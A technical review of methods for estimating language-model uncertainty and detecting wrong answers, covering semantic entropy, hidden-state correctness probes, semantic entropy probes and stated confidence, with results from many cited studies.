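"Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two right answers. A model that gives each half the time is always right, but its semantic entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as if it split its answers evenly between a right one and a wrong one.

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with 539 questions, each written in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer. It tested 16 methods on five models, including GPT-4.1. Each method's score reflects how much accuracy rises when the most uncertain answers are dropped, with 1 for matching a perfect ranking and 0 for doing no better than dropping answers at random. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the single-answer questions and 0.429 on those with several right answers. Every other method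 also scored lower when there were several right answers, and stated confidence fell furthest, from 0.611 to 0.262. Valid variety is therefore also a problem for methods that don't compare samples.

Another test mixed the vague questions with the single-answer ones and counted a request for clarification as the only correct response to a vague question. Semantic entropy scored 0.444. A model may settle on one reading of a vague question and repeat the same answer, so its entropy is low when it should have asked what the user meant. Questions with several right answers can cause the opposite error.

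*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that the spread of a model's answers is a poor measure of a question's ambiguity. If asked "Who won the championship in 2024?", a model that knows about only one sport may give the same name every time, which hides the ambiguity. A model that is guessing may give many names even when the question is clear. The paper proposes measuring uncertainty over the plausible readings of the question before the model answers.

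Models may also produce a wider variety of correct answers as they improve. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) drew 200 samples for each question and found that answer entropy predicted success on programming problems less well as models got larger. The larger models solved harder problems but often wrote many different correct programs.

### Clusters that split or merge meanings

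Llama 2 70B Chat was asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It sometimes gave the date 1 October 1998 and sometimes just the year. Farquhar and colleagues' procedure puts two answers in the same cluster only if each entails the other. The year doesn't entail the full date, so the procedure separated them and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Two full dates and one year have a discrete entropy of 0.64, though few people asking the question would care about the difference between the answers. Accepting entailment in one direction would fix this case, but it would also let the vague answer "Queen Elizabeth" match both Elizabeth I and Elizabeth II.

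The clustering rule can greatly change how often samples appear to agree. In the preprint *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten samples for each of 790 TruthfulQA questions. A rule based on shared word pairs put all ten samples in one cluster for 40% of the questions, and a rule based on sentence embeddings did so for 79%. Two embedding models with the same similarity cut-off also gave different rates, 78% and 92%. Word-pair rules tend to split paraphrases, while embeddings can merge sentences that differ only in a digit or a name, such as KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D.

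### Answers that the samples miss

A meaning with a probability of 0.05 fails to appear in ten samples 60% of the time. Using the word-pair rule, Liu found that three samples were unanimous on 46% of questions and ten samples on 40%, so the seven extra samples revealed a second meaning on only about 6% of questions. Temperature made a bigger difference. Samples were unanimous on 62% of questions at a temperature of 0.3 and on 38% at 1.5.

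Missing a meaning does the most harm when that meaning is the right answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models. In 16% to 47% of their wrong outputs, the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2 at the token where the model committed to an answer. If those probabilities held on each run, ten samples at a temperature of 1 would include the right answer at least 89% of the time, so they should expose most errors of this kind.

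### Narrowing after post-training

Developers train a base model to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers people prefer. This can concentrate probability on one answer to a question for which the base model spread probability over several.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. It counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. These rose from 97 in the base model to 1,366 in the instruction-tuned version for Mistral-7B, and from 50 to 1,768 for Qwen3-8B. The team then sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error in an instruction-tuned model. For 68.4% of these errors, all ten samples repeated the same wrong answer. The paper also reports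 that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. In a second comparison in the same paper, Qwen3-8B's confident errors rose tenfold instead of 35-fold. Without the chat format, the instruction-tuned models in that comparison still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so most of the change probably comes from the training itself. The AUROC of 0.51 can't hold for instruction-tuned models in general, because the six models that averaged 0.79 in *Nature* were all instruction-tuned, and Ma and colleagues measured 0.70 for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA.

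The amount of narrowing also differs greatly between models. Liu found that Qwen3-14B gave unanimous answers to 1.0% of questions before post-training and 28.5% after it. The rate after post-training was 5.5% for a small Llama model, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for Tulu 3, a model built on Llama with a different training recipe. In one series of checkpoints, the rate was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after training on example answers and 4.0% after training on preferences between answers. Liu's AUROCs deserve less weight than these rates because, unlike the rates, they depend on a judge model marking answers right or wrong, and the judge agreed only moderately with TruthfulQA's reference answers.

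### The clustering critique

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in the ICML paper *Position* that most uncertainty methods for language models are forms of unsupervised clustering. A clustering algorithm groups data without labels. It can measure how tight the groups are but cannot check whether they match anything in the world.

Chen and colleagues argue that uncertainty estimates based on clustering measure whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are true. In an example from their conference slides, a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" three times, and the agreement makes the wrong answer look trustworthy. Their criticism covers semantic entropy, which clusters answers explicitly, and methods that link similar answers in a network and estimate the number of groups from the network's eigenvalues. They also include P(True) because, they say, a model's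 hidden states divide into regions of high and low belief, and asking the model whether an answer is true tests which region the answer falls in. They exempt classifiers trained on answers marked right or wrong, ensembles of separately trained models, and plain token entropy.

Farquhar and colleagues had already answered part of this. They wrote that semantic entropy "does not guarantee factuality", and defended it by saying that confabulations made up a large share of the errors in their tests.

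The two sides agree about what semantic entropy measures but differ on whether that is enough. For the models of 2023, an average AUROC of 0.79 is good evidence that arbitrary errors were common. The case is weaker for later models, given the scaling trend that Tan and colleagues found and the share of unanimous answers that were wrong in Ma and colleagues' tests. Chen and colleagues also object that an average AUROC can hide the most dangerous errors. They would instead measure how many errors a method catches while raising false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. Semantic entropy would miss every unanimous error in such a test, because it could only catch one by flagging every unanimous correct answer too.

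Chen and colleagues' argument about P(True) is less convincing. Their main evidence is a plot in which the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B separate according to the P(True) score, but some separation is to be expected because the model computes P(True) from its hidden states. They also took the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain and divided the number on both lists by the number on at least one. For semantic entropy and P(True), this overlap was 0.08, barely above the 0.05 expected from two random lists. They present the disagreement as a sign that the scores are unreliable, but it also fits poorly with their claim that the methods all measure the same thing. P(True) also did better than semantic entropy on nearly all of Tan and colleagues' sets of self-consistent errors.

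Chen and colleagues consider the objection that uncertainty should describe a model's belief, even when the belief is false. They accept that such a measure is useful for research but argue that a safeguard must track whether answers are true. These points can both hold, since low entropy on "Sydney" accurately describes what the model will answer but doesn't warn that the answer is wrong.

### Using logits when every sample agrees

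*Semantic Energy* tries to separate correct unanimous answers from wrong ones by using logits, the raw token scores that a model converts into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits. If there are two candidate tokens, the first gets a probability of 0.993 whether their logits are 20 and 15 or 10 and 5. Ma and colleagues argue that the lost information is useful because logits tend to be higher on inputs like those the model saw in training.

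Their method samples and clusters answers as semantic entropy does. For a cluster C from n samples, the uncertainty score is:

U(C) = −(1/n) Σ (average logit of the tokens in answer s), summed over all answers s in C

Lower scores mean more confidence. If all ten answers fall in one cluster and have an average logit of 20, the score is −20. If their average logit is 12, the score is −12, although semantic entropy is 0 in both cases. If only seven of the ten answers fall in the cluster and those seven have an average logit of 20, the score is −14, so disagreement also raises the score.

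Across two models and two datasets, this raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06. On questions with a single cluster, where semantic entropy always has an AUROC of 0.50, it reached 0.59 to 0.67, which still leaves many confident errors undetected. The main comparison was only with semantic entropy, so the results don't show that logits beat simpler token-level scores. In Liu's tests, token entropy from a single run had an AUROC of 0.60 on unanimous questions, though on different data. Ma and colleagues also concede that the training objective doesn't fix the scale of the logits, so any link with familiarity is a side effect of how developers initialize and regularize the model. The method needs access to logits, which are seldom available for closed models.

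### Checking with a second model

A second model may not repeat the first one's mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore passed the first model's answer to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average of the scores from the two models' probes, with the weight chosen on validation data. On self-consistent errors, AUROC rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

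Part of the gain comes from using a more knowledgeable checker. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to SciQ questions, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama as the checker raised AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879. When the checker was Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave no weight to the smaller model's own hidden states. But a 3-billion-parameter Llama also raised AUROC, to 0.845, so a checker can help without being larger than the model it checks.

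This repair needs marked answers and access to hidden states, while sampling methods need neither. A simpler check would be to ask both models the question and compare their answers. The small overlap in their errors suggests that this would expose many self-consistent mistakes, but it would also flag correct answers when the second model is wrong. Neither check is likely to help much when both models have learned the same misconception.

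## How is a correctness classifier trained, and what does it learn?

A correctness classifier is trained on answers labeled right or wrong. Unlike semantic entropy, it can therefore detect some errors that a model repeats in every sample. But it learns any features that separate right answers from wrong ones in its training data, and some of these have little to do with the target model's knowledge.

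### From marked answers to a probability

To build the training set, a researcher runs the target model on questions with reference answers, marks each answer as correct or incorrect, and stores the mark with the classifier's input. Orgad, Toker and colleagues did this in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) for four Mistral and Llama 3 models on ten datasets, including trivia, maths and film reviews. They left out refusals, which are easy to recognize and would have made the classifier look better than it was. Each set of marks applies to only one model, because different models get different questions right.

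The simplest probe is a logistic regression on a hidden state h:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (0.8, 0.3, 1.0) and b = −0.3. Then w·h + b = 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.5, and the sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.82.

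Fitting the probe means choosing the w and b that minimize the total loss on the training answers. The loss is −ln p for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. When p is 0.82, the loss is 0.2 if the answer is right and 1.7 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

Real hidden states are much longer, with 4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) trained short-answer probes on about 2,000 examples. When a linear probe has more weights than examples, it can nearly always fit every training mark, even if the marks are random. Researchers therefore add a penalty for large weights and test the probe only on questions not used in training.

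A probe that fits its training data too closely gives probabilities too near 0 or 1. One remedy is to fit two more numbers, a and c, on held-out marked answers and report sigmoid(a(w·h + b) + c) instead. With a = 0.5 and c = 0, the 0.82 above becomes 0.68. If a is positive, this leaves AUROC unchanged.

Researchers have also tried neural networks and other more complex classifiers. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) argues that simple probes are enough, because hidden states for right and wrong answers differ mainly in their average.

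### Which layer and which token

A researcher must choose which layer's hidden state the probe reads, and at which token. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe for each layer and picked the one that did best on validation questions, which were separate from the test questions. Middle and later layers usually worked best. Kossen and colleagues found that the last layers were less useful for sentence-length answers than for short ones, probably because those layers are mostly used to predict the next word.

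The choice of token mattered more. In the answer "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct. Orgad and colleagues used a language model to find this part of each answer and then compared probes at different token positions. The table gives AUROCs for two instruction-tuned models.

| Where the probe reads | Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, maths |
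|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Last token of the whole reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| No probe: lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Giving the probe access to the answer raised AUROC by at least 0.20 on maths but only 0.06 to 0.09 on trivia, so on trivia most of what the probe could detect was already present before the model wrote anything. A probe at the end of the question can't distinguish between possible answers, because the hidden state there is the same whichever one the model gives. In the last row, a score that requires no training came within 0.04 of the best probe for Llama 3 on TriviaQA.

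### What the classifier can see

A classifier can use the text of the question and answer, or the question alone, instead of hidden states. Text-only classifiers work for closed models because they require only answers marked for correctness. They can learn about the target model only from those marks, because the text doesn't show how the model arrived at a particular answer.

| Input | Possible for closed models | Can rank two answers to one question |
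|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at or after the answer | No | Yes |
| Hidden state before the answer | No | No |
| Text of the question and answer | Yes | Yes |
| Text of the question | Yes | No |

P(IK) is an early example of a classifier that predicts correctness before the model answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a paper from Anthropic, added an output layer to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and trained them to predict what share of their answers to a question, sampled at a temperature of 1, would be correct. If a model gets a question right in six of ten samples, P(IK) should be about 0.6.

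The models learned to predict well whether they could answer the kinds of question they had trained on. When they were trained only on trivia, P(IK), the predicted probability that the model knows the answer, still partly separated the maths, story-completion and programming questions that the model could answer from those it couldn't, but it was poorly calibrated on them. P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer, although the training questions had come without documents.

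The researchers acknowledged that P(IK) might be learning how hard a question is in general instead of whether this model can answer it. They compared two similarly capable models and found limited evidence that P(IK) was partly specific to the model.

### Training on semantic entropy instead of correctness

Kossen and colleagues kept the logistic probe but trained it to predict whether a model's sampled answers to a question would have high or low semantic entropy. Training this semantic entropy probe doesn't require correct answers to the questions, so any collection of questions can be used.

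For each training question, the team stored a hidden state from the model's most likely answer. They then sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and computed the discrete semantic entropy. They split the entropies into two classes at the cut-off that minimized the total squared distance between each entropy and the average of its class. For instance, entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.6 and 1.9 would split between 0.33 and 1.6. After training, the probe needs only one run of the model, and a version that reads the last token of the question works without generating an answer.

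Kossen and colleagues first tested whether the probes could predict the entropy class. For short answers, the probes achieved AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset, and did slightly worse when reading the hidden state before the answer. On BioASQ, a biomedical dataset with many yes/no questions, a probe on Llama 2 7B did very well even at early layers. The researchers suspect that it was recognizing yes/no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they allow few different answers.

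Adding a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question lowered Llama 2 7B's average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had never trained on questions with passages. The questions themselves were unchanged, so the probe can't have relied only on their topic or form.

In a second test, Kossen and colleagues compared how well the entropy probes and accuracy probes detected wrong answers. Accuracy probes are the same kind of classifier, but trained on correctness marks. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two performed about equally well. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favor of the accuracy probes to 0.028 in favor of the entropy probes, and most differences were within two standard errors of zero.

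The entropy probes did better than the accuracy probes on new datasets, in a test where each probe was trained on one of four question-answering datasets and tested on the other three. With short answers, the entropy probes led by 0.105 for Mistral 7B, 0.099 for Phi-3 Mini and 0.077 for Llama 2 7B. The lead was 0.062 for Llama 3 70B, and 0.079 and 0.022 for Llama 2 70B in its two answer-length settings. These leads show that the accuracy probes' performance dropped more on new datasets. Semantic entropy computed from ten fresh samples still detected errors better than either probe on these datasets, so the entropy probes don't fully replace sampling.

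One explanation from Kossen and colleagues is that the spread of a model's answers is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the outside world and on how well someone marked the answers. The probes did predict entropy more accurately than correctness. Another explanation is that accuracy probes learn features peculiar to their training data, such as a subject in which the model does badly.

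The choice between the two probes also depends on which errors matter. When a model repeats a wrong answer in all ten samples, the entropy is zero, so the entropy probe is trained to classify the case as safe, whereas an accuracy probe is trained to classify it as incorrect.

### Predicting success from the question alone

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tested how much of a probe's success could come from the question. They gave each question to sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The encoder had no access to Llama 3 and has little factual knowledge, yet the classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

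Several features of the datasets make this possible. Models do better in some subjects than in others, so the topic of a question helps to predict success. So does its form, because a guess between two options is right half the time, while a guess at a name is almost always wrong. Incomplete answer keys create a third shortcut. If a dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that gives another of his fields is marked wrong, and the classifier learns to predict failure on questions of that type.

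Seo and colleagues then removed some of these shortcuts. ParaRel, a dataset of simple facts, labels its questions by domain, so they could train on some domains and test on others. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3 8B. The token score is based on the highest probabilities for the first answer token when the model is told to answer in one word.

| Predictor | Original ParaRel | Separate domains for training and testing |
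|---|---|---|
| Small encoder reading the question | 0.826 | 0.576 |
| Probe on Llama 3's hidden states | 0.888 | 0.703 |
| Token score | 0.692 | 0.731 |
| Probe and token score combined | 0.890 | 0.761 |

On the original data, the probe's AUROC was only 0.062 higher than that of an encoder with no access to the target model, and the gap was 0.029 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Separating the domains lowered the probe's AUROC sharply, but its lead over the encoder roughly doubled, from 0.062 to 0.128. The probe was therefore using some information in the hidden states that the small encoder could not get from the question, though much less than its original score suggested.

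The token score outperformed the probe on new domains, even though it is a single number and the probe uses thousands. This result depended on the one-word instruction. Without it, the token score reached only 0.595.

Seo and colleagues subtract the encoder's AUROC from the probe's and treat the difference as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This is a rough measure because AUROCs aren't additive, and it probably overestimates that awareness. A small encoder can detect that a question is about geography but may not detect that the town in it is obscure. A larger model might detect both, and its hidden states could then reflect how hard the question is for most models.

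They make a related criticism of SelfAware, a dataset that tests whether models recognize unanswerable questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" Each question has the same label for every model, so success requires understanding the question but no self-knowledge.

### Errors that look like recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something, true or false. A model that knows nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with an arbitrary guess, such as Portland. If it completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with Chicago, the answer is also wrong, but it draws on a strong association from the training data. The same association gives the correct answer when the question is where Obama studied.

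To separate these two kinds of error, they turned facts from Wikidata into 12,293 unfinished sentences and had Llama 3 8B complete them. They repeated each run while preventing the last token from drawing on the tokens of the subject's name, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, because it depended heavily on the subject, and unassociated otherwise. This gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

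Each kind of error had its own detector, trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3 8B.

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Results were similar for Mistral 7B, where the probe scored 0.92 for unassociated errors and 0.63 for associated ones. This fits the arrangement of hidden states in the later layers, where unassociated errors clustered together and associated errors overlapped with correct answers.

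Cheang and colleagues classed errors as associated if they depended on the subject, as correct answers do, so some of the overlap follows from how they sorted the errors. They acknowledge this for their results on attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens. But they also found the similarity when they directly corrupted the hidden states of the subject's name, which was not part of the sorting rule. An AUROC of 0.69 is also well above chance, so the hidden states carry some information about whether a recalled answer is right.

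Associated errors were only 16% of all errors but about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects, which are probably the ones users ask about most. Cheang and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, which don't depend on Llama 3. The probe scored best on unassociated errors, but page views alone detected those errors nearly as well.

### Evidence that probes read more than difficulty

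Question difficulty can't explain one of Orgad and colleagues' results. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used their probe to pick the one most likely to be correct. All 30 answered the same question, so a probe that had learned only the question's topic, form and difficulty would do no better than a random choice. The probe's choices raised accuracy on trivia, maths and a test of pronoun resolution. When the model showed no clear preference for the right answer, the gain reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. The probe must therefore have responded to something about the individual answers. This could still be their general plausibility, which another model reading the same text might also detect.

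They also trained probes to predict what kinds of answers a model would give to a TriviaQA question over 30 samples. The probes identified questions on which the model gave many different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions on which it mostly repeated one wrong answer, the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67. Cheang and colleagues sorted errors quite differently, but they also found that hidden states reveal guessing much more clearly than settled mistakes.

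Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, report that a classifier can predict correctness with about 75% accuracy from the hidden state at the first output token. They tested six models on TriviaQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Always predicting the more common outcome was right 54% to 74% of the time, which makes the 75% less impressive. For Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, the classifier's accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 73.5% for always predicting the more common outcome, and its AUROC was 0.62. AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 across all models and both datasets. The classifiers were random forests, which combine many decision trees, so a linear probe might have given different results.

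Classifiers did better with features from the logit lens, a technique that converts the hidden state at each layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. On TriviaQA, these features gave AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85. The most useful features came from the final layer and measured how uncertain the model was about its next token. Much of the available information was therefore close to what ordinary token probabilities provide. However, classifiers that used only the earlier layers did better than those that used only the final layer.

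### Transfer to new datasets

If probes detected a general signal of correctness, a probe trained on one dataset should work on another. Orgad and colleagues tested this on all pairs of their ten datasets. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but the probes rarely did better than using the lowest token score in the answer, which needs no training. Transfer worked best between tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

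Even these results overstate how well the probes would work in practice. If a probe ranked answers backwards on a new dataset, with an AUROC of 0.3, Orgad and colleagues counted it as 0.7 because the hidden states still carried a signal. That is reasonable for studying what a model represents, but a user without answers from the new dataset marked correct or incorrect wouldn't know to reverse the scores.

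Research in 2026 found similar limits in newer models and other kinds of detector. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) improves on a linear probe in most tests within a dataset by also learning an addition to the prompt. In tests on several Qwen3 models, neither method transferred reliably to a third question-answering dataset after training on two others. The paper suggests that the datasets differ too much in answer format and type of error.

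*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested detectors built from individual neurons in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It trained each detector on one of six subject areas, including law, finance and science, and tested it on the others. In every model, detectors performed worse outside the subject area they were trained on, and the paper concludes that different subjects involve different neurons.

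Probes were more successful on an easier task. *Grounding Probes* (2026) checks whether a supplied document supports an answer, using the hidden states of a second model that reads both. The task is easier because the evidence is in the input, so the probe doesn't have to assess information stored in a model. When applied to a different question-answering benchmark, the probes had AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.94, but the default threshold for flagging an answer became less accurate. Using a probe on new data would therefore require some labelled answers to reset the threshold, even if the probe still ranks answers well.

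The same paper shows how mixing tasks can inflate a probe's score. The probe's AUROC was 0.894 with all tasks pooled and 0.859 when computed within each task and averaged. Error rates differ between tasks, so a probe can raise its pooled AUROC somewhat just by identifying the task.

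## How is a model asked for its confidence, and what makes the answer more accurate?

Asking a model for its confidence is simple, but the model can write "95%" as easily after a wrong answer as after a right one. Much of the research is therefore about making the stated confidence match how often the model is right.

### Forms of the question

The table gives a sample prompt for each common form, adapted to the Chipmunks question.

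| Form | Sample prompt | What the experimenter records |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | Question: Who was the man behind The Chipmunks? Proposed answer: David Seville. Is the proposed answer (A) True or (B) False? | The probability of "(A)" |
| Stated percentage | Who was the man behind The Chipmunks? Give your answer, then your confidence that it is right, from 0% to 100%. | The number written |
| Verbal phrase | Who was the man behind The Chipmunks? Give your answer, then pick the phrase that fits your confidence, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". | The phrase, converted to a number |
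| Yes/no before attempting | Could you correctly say who was the man behind The Chipmunks? Don't answer the question. Reply yes or no. | The word, or the probability of "yes" |

P(True) can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas written percentages tend to cluster at a few values, which produces many ties. Phrases have to be converted to numbers before scoring. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, offered ten phrases, each with its own range, so that "almost certain" meant 0.9 to 1.0. Some prompts also include a warning. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, told the model that users would rely on its estimate and asked it not to overestimate.

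A model asked for its confidence before it attempts a question can reply with a number. One of the prompts in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) asks only for a rating from 0 to 10 of how confident the model is about how to answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* describes early experiments in which models learned to reply with a percentage when asked how confidently they could answer. The researchers hoped that worked examples in the prompt would help these models on new kinds of question, but they saw no major gains and switched to the added output layer that gives P(IK). A model that reasons at length may solve the problem before replying, in which case its judgement comes after the attempt.

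### Findings from 2022 and 2023

The same Anthropic paper tested P(True) on base models. When the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice tests, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Models had more difficulty judging their own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones.

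Models of every size judged answers more accurately when smaller models had written them. This makes sense because a model assigns a fair amount of probability to its own wrong answers. Showing a model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them improved its judgments considerably for short answers, but less for long solutions and programs.

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions to state its confidence after each answer. The target confidence was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question, so if GPT-3 got 30% of a type right, every answer of that type had a target of 30%. They tested the model on two new sets of questions and compared its stated confidence with a trained version of P(True) and with the probability the model assigned to the answer itself. The table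 gives Brier scores.

| Source of the confidence | Questions with several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| P(True), after training | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Probability of the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| The same confidence for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence was clearly the best on the first set, but on the second it did no better than assigning every answer the same confidence. The training targets may partly explain this. Lin, Hilton and Evans point out that their method could assign low confidence to "10 × 10 = 100" because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications. A model trained this way learns how hard a type of problem is for GPT-3 rather than whether a particular answer is right.

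Companies then began to train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give answers that people rate highly. This training tends to push token probabilities towards 0 and 1. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected one such model's calibration. On a two-option question, that temperature lowers a probability of 98% to 83%.

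Users of closed models often can't make such a correction because they don't see the probabilities, but they may not need to. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that for models such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, confidence stated in words was usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often with about half the ECE.

Even when a model's stated confidence became better calibrated, it was not necessarily well calibrated. Podolak and Verma describe a problem reported in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), in which a model may give one answer with 100% confidence and then a different answer with 95% confidence on a second run. If only one answer can be right, the two confidences can't both be accurate.

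### Overconfidence and format in newer models

Overconfidence is still common in open models. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chose the 85% or 95% confidence level for more than 80% of TriviaQA questions but answered only 72% correctly. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, did worse in Cacioli's *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026). It stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its TriviaQA answers but got only 57.2% right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, barely above chance. Cacioli also reports that stated confidence was uninformative in seven frontier models, but that result comes from his own earlier work and needs checking by others.

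Unlike Gemma, DeepSeek Flash was underconfident. Its P(True) averaged well below its accuracy in the tests by Meyer and colleagues. The difference may be partly due to the format, because DeepSeek Flash judged a finished answer in a second prompt, while Gemma stated its confidence along with the answer.

Question format can also distort comparisons between models. Yoon and colleagues noticed that on some multiple-choice tests, ordinary models had a higher AUROC than models trained to reason at length. The ordinary models stated 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it wasn't, they picked the nearest option and stated 85%. A missing answer is good evidence of a mistake, so the two levels ranked answers fairly well, but that evidence came from the list of options, which an open question doesn't have. The ordinary models still had worse Brier scores than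 the reasoning models, because 85% was far too high for answers that were often wrong.

When Anthropic researchers replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", their models chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration fell, even with worked examples.

Some findings hold across formats. Yoon and colleagues repeated their comparison with phrases alone, plain numbers and several more elaborate prompts, and the reasoning models remained better calibrated each time.

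### Reasoning before reporting

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before its answer, in which it may try several approaches and check its work. Podolak and Verma tested whether this text makes the confidence the model then states more accurate. They gave 270 questions from five datasets to DeepSeek R1-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model. About half the questions were maths problems, and most of the rest asked for facts.

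They shortened the reasoning by cutting it off at a fixed number of tokens and making the model answer, and lengthened it by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop. The model then gave its answer and its confidence as a percentage. They computed semantic entropy from ten answers sampled without reasoning, which took about 220 tokens per question in total. The table compares the methods at similar numbers of tokens and includes a no-reasoning version for reference.

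| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, facts | AUROC, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, no reasoning | 39% | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Stated percentage, about 200 tokens of reasoning | 55% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten short answers | 37% | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

When the model reasoned for about 3,400 tokens, its stated percentage reached an AUROC of 0.851 across all questions, close to that of semantic entropy. On factual questions, longer reasoning made the percentage better at separating correct from incorrect answers but didn't make the answers more accurate.

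The percentages improved mainly in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, but they remained too high. Between 100 and 500 tokens, average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones. A user who took 80% literally would still trust many wrong answers, although rejecting answers below 90% might remove a good share of them.

The comparison with semantic entropy is also less direct than it looks in the table, because the two methods were tested on different answers. Semantic entropy was applied to the most common of the ten short answers, which was right on 25% of the maths problems, while the stated percentage was for an answer reached after reasoning, which was right on 56%. A method can have a higher AUROC just because its wrong answers are easier to spot.

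Podolak and Verma explain their results by saying that a model can't report its uncertainty directly and has to write out alternatives first. To test this, they gave DeepSeek's chains of thought to a second model, GPT-4o mini, which listed the candidate answers and estimated which one DeepSeek would choose. The entropy of these estimates detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, nearly the same as that of DeepSeek's own percentages after 3,400 tokens.

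This shows that the text contained enough information to do about as well, but DeepSeek may also have used other information. The correlation between the two scores was 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful. The AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions without reasoning also suggests that the model had some usable information from the start.

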